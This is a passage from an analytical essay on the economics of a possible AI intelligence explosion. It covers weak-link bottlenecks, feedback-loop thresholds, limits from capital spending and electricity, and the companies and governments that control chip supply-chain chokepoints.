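All these results assume that abundant AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, and this assumption matters more than any of the weights. In the model, a research team with enough AI can always go faster, even if people still do most kinds of task. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes the opposite, treating tasks as weak links, each of which can hold back everything else.

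Restaurants are a simple example. A kitchen with an unlimited supply of chopped onions can't serve many more meals than before, because it still needs cooks, stoves and tables. Jones and Tonetti express this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which they set at 0.3. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

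| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +1% | +2% | +6% | Infinite |
| All cognitive labour, a third of the economy | Under +20% | +50% | +238% | Infinite |

The last column shows the assumption in the explosion model. The other columns help explain why economists and AI researchers make such different forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this disagreement largely to weak links.

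The numbers are small partly because the calculation assumes that everyone whose work AI has taken over stays idle. Cognitive work is about half of all labour, so if those people moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the number of workers there would double. At σ = 0.3, output would then rise by nearly 50% instead of under 20%, which is still far from an explosion.

Weak links make confined growth much easier to imagine. In the explosion model, AI that does 5% of workers' tasks doubles output when the AI workforce grows a millionfold. If σ is 0.5, even AI that is infinitely productive at those tasks raises output by only about 3%. An explosion could therefore leave little trace in national statistics even after AI had spread to some other industries.

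But if software and chip research also have weak links, partial automation may not start an explosion there either. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95% of research costs, research would go about 3.6 times as fast at σ = 0.3. Moving human researchers to the remaining tasks would increase the speed-up, but it would still have a limit.

For an explosion to leave the rest of the economy mostly unchanged, AI must therefore do all, or very nearly all, of the tasks in software and chip research, so that no weak link remains there, while many essential tasks elsewhere still need people. Near-complete automation is more plausible in software than in chip research, where someone has to run the test wafers.

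### The forecasts of Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting AI automate both production and research over time. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, in which machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration.

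In the other version, machines in every industry improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the paper puts at 0.5% a year.

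A simplified formula in the paper shows why even the faster version takes decades:

years to infinity = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and its threshold is 1, as in the explosion condition. In the faster version, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2% a year, so the formula gives 23 years. With the same starting growth and a Φ of 1.1, it would give nearly 240. We therefore learn little about timing from knowing that Φ is above 1. The explosion could come much sooner in an AI industry that starts out growing much faster than the economy.

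These forecasts count less against a confined explosion than they first appear to. The model has a single process of automation for the whole economy, so AI researchers can't be automated decades before nurses and electricians. This assumption makes a confined explosion impossible in the model, and the paper presents no evidence against one. The explosion model has the opposite limitation. Each field can have its own share of automated tasks, but those shares are fixed and there are no weak links.

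The historical measurements are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in American business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Calibrating to the smaller gap would lower the forecast of future growth even further.

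Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the forecasts are too slow. It expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Someone could agree completely with Jones about weak links and still expect AI to take over tasks sooner.

AI could be dangerous even if growth were slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to national output and still help someone hack the financial system.

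### How fast automation would have to move

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but argue that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. As AI workers become more plentiful, each additional one adds less, because the work is limited by the tasks humans still do. Automating some of those tasks gives the AI workforce more to do.

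For a sense of the speed required, suppose σ is 0.5, the number of human researchers stays constant, and AI starts with a fifth of the tasks in chip research. At first, 10% more AI labour has the same effect as 2% more labour of every kind. With returns of 5, that is just enough to reach the threshold. The table shows how this effect weakens if AI gets no new tasks, and how many tasks it would need to keep the effect constant.

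| Growth of the AI workforce | Effect of 10% more AI labour if AI keeps a fifth of tasks | Share of tasks AI needs to keep the effect at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 20% |
| Tenfold | 0.24% | 44% |
| Hundredfold | 0.025% | 71% |
| Thousandfold | 0.0025% | 89% |

If AI keeps doing the same fifth of tasks, the loop loses most of its strength after the first tenfold increase. The 20% threshold for chip research, like the 17% and 13% thresholds, is therefore only a starting point. If the AI workforce grew as fast as effective compute has recently, AI's share of chip research would have to rise from a fifth to nearly nine tenths in three years.

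Software research may be changing that quickly, judging by Anthropic's figures for work that AI does largely on its own. Chip companies have published nothing comparable, and their best-documented successes cover a narrow part of the work. The last tenth of tasks could also take the longest to automate, because it would probably include the physical experiments.

The reply therefore holds as a claim about what is possible. But it relies on the speed of automation instead of the level, and while both are unknown, speed is harder to measure in advance. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work is also unknown. He suggests measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when more agents stop helping.

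### Rough odds and distant limits

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives probabilities instead of a threshold. These are guesses based on estimated returns, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Type of explosion | Chance that the newest loop alone accelerates | Chance that all its loops together accelerate | Total room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
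| Software only | 50% | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software plus chip technology | 65% | 75% | 18 |
| All three loops | 80% | 90% | 23 |

Each type of intelligence explosion adds a feedback loop to the type before it. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5%, and the chance that the two combined would accelerate would be higher still. Forethought estimates 75% for the combination because the loops are likely to succeed or fail together. For example, the chip-technology and chip-production loops would both be weaker if more computing added little intelligence, and all three loops would be weaker if research depended more on slow experiments than on clever researchers.

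The case for an explosion that needs chip research but no new factories rests on the increase from 50% to 75%. I would trust the direction of that increase more than its size. Adding a second feedback loop can only help, and chip research has had high returns for decades. But the 65% for chip technology rests largely on the Moore's Law figure. It also assumes that AI has already automated all the cognitive work at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so it doesn't account for the chance that this automation never happens.

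The last column shows the total room for improvement in each loop: 12 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production using energy captured on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would add another 9. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹ operations of training, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save 5 orders of magnitude, and they guess that another 7 are possible.

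If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, better software would provide about four more jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and better chip technology about two. Most of the potential progress is therefore in the software feedback loop, which needs the fewest outside companies. The software estimate is also the least certain, because nobody knows how much more efficiently machines can learn than brains do. The chip estimate is more firmly based on physics, though most of the gain depends on a new kind of chip.

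A feedback loop that starts further from the limits can also reach a higher top speed, because it has longer to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at around 100 times the recent pace, or one doubling of effective compute a day, although human obstacles or technical delays could keep progress far below that.

In their scenario where a software-only explosion stalls, software first improves by about three orders of magnitude, roughly one GPT-sized jump. The later explosions, driven by chips, start somewhat slowly but eventually become extremely fast.

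## What AI and chip companies need from the rest of the economy

An intelligence explosion that needs more chips also needs money, electricity, buildings, raw materials and customers, and AI and chip companies get nearly all of these from the rest of the economy. So far they have mostly outbid other buyers. That works while the industry is small compared with the economy it buys from, and simple arithmetic shows how long that can last.

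### How long spending could keep doubling

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, though the total depends on what is counted. The 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone add up to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The research firm Gartner estimates a worldwide total of $1.56 trillion for 2026 (Business Standard, *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*), but Gartner includes devices, according to *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026).

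The world produced $118 trillion of goods and services in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. If AI spending is $1 trillion in 2026 and doubles every year, it reaches $64 trillion in 2032 and $128 trillion in 2033, more than the world produced in 2025. If the world economy keeps growing at last year's rate of 6% in current dollars, AI spending would exceed world output in 2034 instead.

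Actual spending has grown a little more slowly than that. The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds average growth of 70% a year for the same four companies plus Oracle. Every row of the table starts from $1 trillion in 2026.

| Growth in spending per year | Where the rate comes from | Passes world output of 2025 | Passes world output growing 6% a year |
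|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Illustration | 2033 | 2034 |
| 84% | Four companies, third quarter of 2026 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 70% | Five companies since GPT-4 | 2035 | 2037 |
| 53% | Gartner's forecast for 2027 | 2038 | 2040 |

None of these crossings can happen, because investment is part of world output and some of that output has to go to consumption, including food. AI investment would strain the rest of the economy years earlier. If it doubled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2028, close to the $4.3 trillion a year that American businesses spend on offices, factories, machinery and software, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By 2030 it would take a tenth of everything the world produces.

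Spending could keep doubling if world output doubled too, perhaps because robots were building power stations and mines as well as chip factories. But then the growth would no longer be confined to the AI and chip industries.

This arithmetic applies to the number of chips and has little bearing on their quality. At today's prices, spending can grow about a hundredfold before it takes up the entire world economy, so buying more chips can add at most two orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues guess that there is room for six from better chip technology and twelve from better software. A company with a fixed budget can get those gains as it replaces old chips and updates its models. Better chips require spending on new machines for new manufacturing processes, but the cost doesn't have to double each time performance does. Davidson and colleagues also guess that there is room for five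 more orders of magnitude from chip production, but they assume an economy far larger than today's.

### Who pays in 2026

Until recently the big companies building data centres could pay for them out of profits from advertising, online shopping and office software, so ordinary consumers and businesses were funding AI whether or not they used it. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together went from having $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025 to being $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had cash left over.

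Lenders and shareholders have to cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five of these companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects their spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Chipmakers are helping some customers raise money. Investors are getting nervous, though, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results.

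AI companies differ because their revenue comes from AI itself. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The operating loss was $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of operating costs. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet these commitments only if its customers soon pay it several times as much as they do now, and growth has slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%.

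### Revenue as a feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues add this dependence on customers to the software loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. With their notation simplified, progress keeps accelerating if

m × s + v × (t + d) + m × v × (e + k) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

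- **s** is how much faster algorithms improve when AI gets 1% more capable.
- **m** is how much more capable AI eventually becomes when algorithmic research goes 1% faster.
- **v** is how much revenue rises when AI gets 1% more capable.
- **t** and **d** are how much capabilities rise with 1% more computing for training, or 1% more data.
- **e** and **k** are how much faster algorithms improve with 1% more computing for experiments, or for running AI researchers.

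The first term is the software loop. The second is revenue paying for bigger training runs and more data, and the third is revenue paying for research that improves the algorithms. If better AI brings in no extra revenue, v is zero and only the software loop is left.

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated only the first term. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that the software loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain while the company's models rose 16 points, or about 9% a point. That makes the first term a little under 0.6, which is probably too high because engineers tend to overestimate their gains.

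The revenue terms have to supply the missing 0.4 or so, and we can use the same numbers to estimate crudely whether they do. If computing makes up two thirds of research input, and hardware and software contribute equally to capabilities, revenue needs to rise by about 4% for each point on the index. AI companies' revenue has been tripling every year while the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, which is 8% a point. Taken at face value, these figures would put a typical AI company past the threshold already.

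The formula shouldn't be taken at face value. Companies also earn more as customers discover what older models can do, as sales efforts bring in business, and as more chips let them serve more people. Anthropic's revenue growth works out to nearly 20% per point, and much of that must come from things other than capabilities. The formula also assumes that a company with twice the revenue can buy twice as many chips. One firm can do that by outbidding the others, but the industry as a whole can't while memory is sold out.

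Across the whole economy, the loop is very weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives who expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If AI improves by 14 points a year, that is 0.02% per point, about two hundred times too little. Output may well respond more strongly as AI improves. Users also get more value from AI than they pay for, but AI companies can't buy chips with value they don't collect. The paper gives this as one reason an acceleration might stall, since the AI industry could "run out of GDP".

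### Electricity, buildings and materials

AI and chip companies need physical inputs as well as money. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice what they use now, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency would have projected more if packaging, memory and power equipment weren't in short supply.

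Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA puts data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts today and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. Patel's ceiling for AI chip production is about 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. One year's chips at that rate would need more capacity than the IEA expects the world's data centres to add in the next four years. Running around the clock, they would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year. If chipmakers' machines ever reached that output, electricity would probably become the new bottleneck.

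Power lines are the slowest part of getting electricity to new data centres. The IEA says a wind or solar plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centres, but transmission work can take three to five times longer. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grid can deliver at its peak. Some operators now generate their own power on site with jet engines instead of waiting for the grid, but turbine blades are scarce.

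Energy supplies can also fail because of events unrelated to AI. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* reports that the war in the Middle East is still disrupting oil supplies, and that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned that energy shortages could weaken the growth that AI investment supports.

The world generates a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so data centres could double their consumption about six times before they used all of it. Available money limits growth to a similar number of doublings. Better chips ease the electricity limit as well, because a chip that does twice as much computing per watt doubles the computing possible on the same grid connection. A software-only explosion would need no new grid connections.

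AI and chip companies need permission to build, which AI can't grant. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The cancellations of the past three years total $85 billion, which is small compared with the industry's total spending, but opposition may grow as the number of sites increases.

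Materials seem to be less of a problem for the chips than for the infrastructure around them. Patel's example of one gigawatt of Nvidia's chips takes about 231,000 wafers, which weigh only about 30 tonnes in total, so silicon won't run out. The heavy materials go into power stations, transformers, cables and concrete. Davidson and colleagues expect scarce minerals to take more work to extract as production grows, but point out that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. A full chip-production loop would also need many new mines, and how quickly those could be opened is a separate question.

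### Where the boom shows up

So far the growth is mainly in investment and in the countries that make the hardware. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because businesses were investing in AI (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Output per hour worked was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Output per hour is one of the first places to look for signs that AI is already making ordinary companies much more productive.

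Much of the spending also leaves the country. When an American company buys Taiwanese servers, US investment and imports both rise, and the servers count as Taiwan's output. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the IMF expects imports to offset AI's boost to the US economy. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and 10.7% for Taiwan in 2026.

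Economists and investors disagree about how much AI will add to growth. In an IMF scenario where companies build more AI and earn high returns on it, world output in 2029 is still only 0.6% above the main forecast, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* estimates how much growth companies must expect to justify their spending, given that they risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow. It finds 5 to 58 percentage points of additional cumulative growth by 2030, with AI making up 8–39% of the economy. That growth may not arrive, since these figures only show what would justify the spending, and companies have overbuilt before. Still, the people paying for the boom evidently expect it to spread beyond the industry.

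AI could be progressing quickly even if national statistics showed little change. Trammell explains that measures of real growth weight each product by its share of spending. If AI services are 1% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, measured growth rises by one percentage point, however extraordinary the AI's work is. Kokotajlo also argues, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that people rely too heavily on world output to judge how fast AI is taking off.

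### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Companies also need other people's ideas. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how much companies need them, as part of an argument about intelligence explosions in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, might improve its AI so quickly that the rest of the world couldn't keep up. An AI that understood its own design could improve the abilities it used to improve itself, which no company can do to its employees. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that no other ape could compete with.

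In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in a week to a month, but he expected its parts to speed up more or less together. Any productive group uses thousands of mostly small innovations made by outsiders. A project that relied only on its own ideas would go without nearly all of these, and its best ideas would leak to rivals or be worth selling to them.

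Developments since then have supported Hanson on one point. Building frontier AI took more than a small, isolated team could supply, including close to a trillion dollars a year, mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and ideas from computer vision.

But Hanson's argument assumes that there are far more innovators outside the project than inside it, and automated research could reverse that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If most of the world's AI research happens inside one or two companies, they have less to learn from everyone else. Automated researchers also don't leave to join a competitor, which removes one of the usual ways a company's ideas reach its rivals.

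The leaks that remain would also help rivals less. Suppose rivals take three months to copy any advance. At today's pace, the leader is three months of progress ahead. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would put the leader ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

These replies are much more convincing for software than for chips. Twenty million AI researchers in a data centre could have excellent ideas about lithography and still lack the mirrors needed to test them. Hanson's picture of scattered knowledge and many suppliers is still better for anything that needs new hardware.

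### Does research come first?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have another reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would stay inside the AI and chip industries. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Research and development takes up about 3.5% of American output, whereas workers earn about 60% of all income, so there is much more to gain from automating work outside R&D. Erdil and Barnett also think research contributed less to past growth than people in the AI industry tend to assume.

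Their second argument is about timing. A researcher's job includes much besides reasoning, such as running experiments, working with colleagues, and keeping a long project on track. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do a large share of other jobs, so broad automation would be well under way before research was fully automated.

Even if the first argument is right, it doesn't settle much, because where AI creates the most value is a different question from where it first speeds up its own development. Research may also matter more than its share of spending suggests, since an idea can be used everywhere once someone has found it.

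The evidence suggests that AI will automate research sooner than other work, at least at the start. Software research is easier to automate than most work because it is digital and quick to check. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely on its own, whereas nine in ten of the executives surveyed said that it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in three years. The contrast is partly due to the first figure measuring tasks and the second measuring results, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

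Erdil and Barnett's argument is more convincing for the last research tasks to be automated. If these require judgement, patience and the ability to learn an unfamiliar job, an AI that masters them is no longer narrow. Research could therefore speed up a good deal while other industries hardly change, but an AI that could replace every researcher would face few technical barriers to doing other office work.

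### How soon other industries would get the AI

Keeping such an AI for research would mean giving up a lot of revenue. Suppose the 20 million AI researchers OpenAI could run could each earn $50,000 a year doing office work for other companies. Together they would earn $1 trillion a year, more than the four largest data centre builders plan to invest in 2026. Wages would fall if so many workers arrived at once, and most companies wouldn't know how to use them. But even a tenth of that income, $100 billion a year, would exceed Anthropic's current annual revenue of about $68 billion.

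An owner might still keep the AI for internal use, either to stop rivals from copying it or because faster research looked more valuable than sales. Chips running AI systems that do research can't serve customers at the same time, and companies already give up some capacity to serve customers in order to run AI internally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

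An AI company could go without customers for a year or two if a rich parent company or a government covered its costs. Anthropic's operating costs are about $70 billion a year, and it would save some of that if it stopped serving the public. The $70 billion is roughly a tenth of what the four big builders are investing. On the more optimistic calculations, a software-only explosion would also need about a year or two to make progress ten times faster. On its own, Anthropic would find it much harder to stop selling, because it has $895 billion of commitments to meet.

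If the owner does sell, software companies and other businesses whose work is already digital could use the AI within weeks. Factories, hospitals and building sites would need robots, or at least new ways of working. Many firms take a year to approve and install new software. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it is today, the model they had chosen would be behind by the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace by the time it was running. Better AI might shorten that wait, since a system that can use the same email, documents and programs as a human employee needs little installation.

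## Who controls the bottlenecks

The owner of a research AI can choose whether to sell it, but nearly every owner runs it on chips that other companies designed, made or installed. The table lists those companies and the states with legal authority over them. It also estimates how soon customers would feel the effects if the leading company refused to supply them, and how long they would need to replace it.

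| Step | Market shares | Main legal authority | Time to replace the leader | When a refusal starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | Netherlands; Germany and the US for key parts | 5–7 years from a working prototype | After a year or more |
| Foundry | TSMC 72.5% overall, about 90% at 3 and 5 nanometres | Taiwan | About 5 years | After about 4 months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC nearly all CoWoS | Taiwan | 1–2 years | After about 2 months |
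| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea; US for Micron | About 6 months, if a rival has capacity | After about 2 months |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 75% of HBM use | US | About 2 years | At the next delivery |
| Installed AI chips | Five American companies 71% | US, and wherever the data centre stands | About a year | The same day |
| Frontier AI companies | OpenAI 10–15% of computing used | US | A few months | The same day |

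The replacement times are rough judgements. The last column is based mostly on production schedules, such as the 16 weeks between making a logic wafer and shipping the chip. If the companies that are hardest to replace, such as ASML, refused to supply their customers, the effects would also take the longest to appear. A data centre operator has many competitors but can cut off a tenant immediately.

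### ASML and Zeiss

ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. Patel recalls that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. A competitor would have to go through the same process.

ASML could refuse a customer and sell the machine to the next one in the queue, since some chipmakers already want to order years ahead, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Losing a major customer permanently would be much more expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter and South Korea for 31%, and a handful of companies make nearly all of those purchases. ASML also needs these companies for its next product, the High-NA machines, which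 print still finer patterns. Samsung and TSMC committed to them during the quarter.

ASML could charge far more for its machines than it has so far. The three or four machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre those chips fill costs about $50 billion. Patel says ASML has never raised prices faster than the machines have improved.

Zeiss could stop ASML from making its machines by withholding their mirrors. But Zeiss would lose its only customer for the mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them, so neither company would gain from a dispute. Governments have different interests, and any of three could halt production. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, the German government has authority over Zeiss, and the US government has authority over the light source, which an ASML subsidiary builds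 in San Diego.

### TSMC decides who goes short

TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These figures cover all types of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced ones.

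Patel said in March that TSMC wasn't raising prices despite the shortage, which means that its managers, rather than the market, decide who goes without. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker". It favors customers who order early, accept contracts they can't cancel and pay deposits. It also favors products with steady demand, and would sooner make Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors than its Trainium AI chips because it expects demand for Graviton to last. Before it commits wafers, TSMC checks whether the customer can also get memory and circuit boards.

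TSMC checks demand with its customers' customers. Stratechery quotes Wei as saying he asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for all their data centres. They told him they had arranged the power years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

Anthropic negotiated the purchase of about a million of Google's newest TPUs in 2025, and Patel thinks it did so before Google's executives understood how valuable the chips would become. Some people at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane. Google then asked TSMC for more capacity, but TSMC offered only 5–10% extra for 2026. Patel inferred this account from wafer orders and data centre contracts, so the motives are partly his guess.

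If TSMC refused to supply Nvidia, it could fill the wafers with other customers' chips within months, but it would later lose funding for its future processes. SemiAnalysis estimates that only Apple and Nvidia are rich enough to fund those processes in advance, and Nvidia would take its money to a competitor. Samsung already makes some chips for Tesla and has entered Nvidia's data centre supply chain, and Amazon and Google use Intel's packaging for part of their output. These alternatives to TSMC are small, but they would grow if it refused to supply Nvidia.

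TSMC does change how it divides capacity among its customers. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated the company's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip division had won a larger share of 3-nanometre wafers.

### Memory makers compete, but everyone is sold out

Customers have switched suppliers fastest in memory. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33% (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they may be quite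 inaccurate. SK Hynix seems to have lost share because it had trouble with data signals in its newest memory, HBM4, and customers were slow to approve it.

In 2026, any one of the three memory makers could hurt an AI company by refusing to supply it, because the other two have no spare capacity. Normally the company could switch suppliers. The memory maker would also now lose little or no profit by refusing, since it could use the wafers for server memory instead. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, and that ordinary memory now earns similar or better margins.

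The makers have given up much of this freedom in long-term contracts. SK Hynix has such agreements with 14 customers for at least half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026). 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports TrendForce's view that price caps in such contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases. South Korea's government has a stronger position than either of the two companies that sell more than four fifths of the world's HBM, because it has authority over both.

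### Nvidia and the companies that design their own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM consumption rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. Nearly all leading AI chips use HBM, so this share is a fair indication of Nvidia's lead over Google, Amazon and AMD.

Nvidia's customers are concentrated too. Cloud giants accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses grew 195% in a year, against 71% for the cloud giants. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel believes Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips among many small operators so that no single buyer ends up with most of the computing power.

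While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can refuse almost anyone and sell the same chips to someone else. But it risks losing the refused customer's future business, because its largest customers all have their own chip programmes. Google is the furthest along, with TPUs providing about three quarters of its AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Amazon has Trainium and OpenAI has Jalapeño. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips but produce far fewer, according to Epoch AI. AMD and Broadcom are less able to refuse customers. AMD's customers could go to Nvidia, and Broadcom's could go to Marvell for similar design help, though changing partners in the middle of a project would delay them by many months.

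A company that designs its own chip no longer pays Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, but it still has to queue for wafers, packaging and memory, usually behind Nvidia. Patel says that Google prefers TPUs for its own work but has had to fill data centres with Nvidia's GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs made. Designing chips in-house therefore weakens Nvidia but leaves TSMC at least as powerful as before.

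### Owners and users of installed chips

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. The companies with the best-known models mostly rent their computing power.

| Company | AI computing used, end of 2025 (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
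|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company |

These medians come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

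Cloud companies have refused a frontier AI company before. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers told OpenAI they would sign no more deals because it didn't have the money. They changed their minds once it had raised $110 billion. Anthropic committed to too little computing, and when its revenue grew quickly it had to rent from operators it would previously have avoided. Some AI companies have paid as much as $2.40 an hour for an H100 that costs about $1.40 an hour to provide. So an AI company with money can find another supplier, a few thousand chips at a time and at a high price, but to replace a gigawatt it would have to wait for new data centres.

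Contracts give tenants some protection. Most of OpenAI's contracts run for five years, and an operator that broke one would lose a very large customer and probably be successfully sued. But the operator could still disconnect the machines, and a software-only explosion might be over before a court ruled.

AI companies also rent computing capacity from their competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which develop rival models, and SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so cutting it off would reduce the value of their investment. A frontier AI company can refuse to serve its own customers at any time, but it would lose their revenue, and most of them could switch to a competitor's model within days.

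### Capacity reserved years ahead

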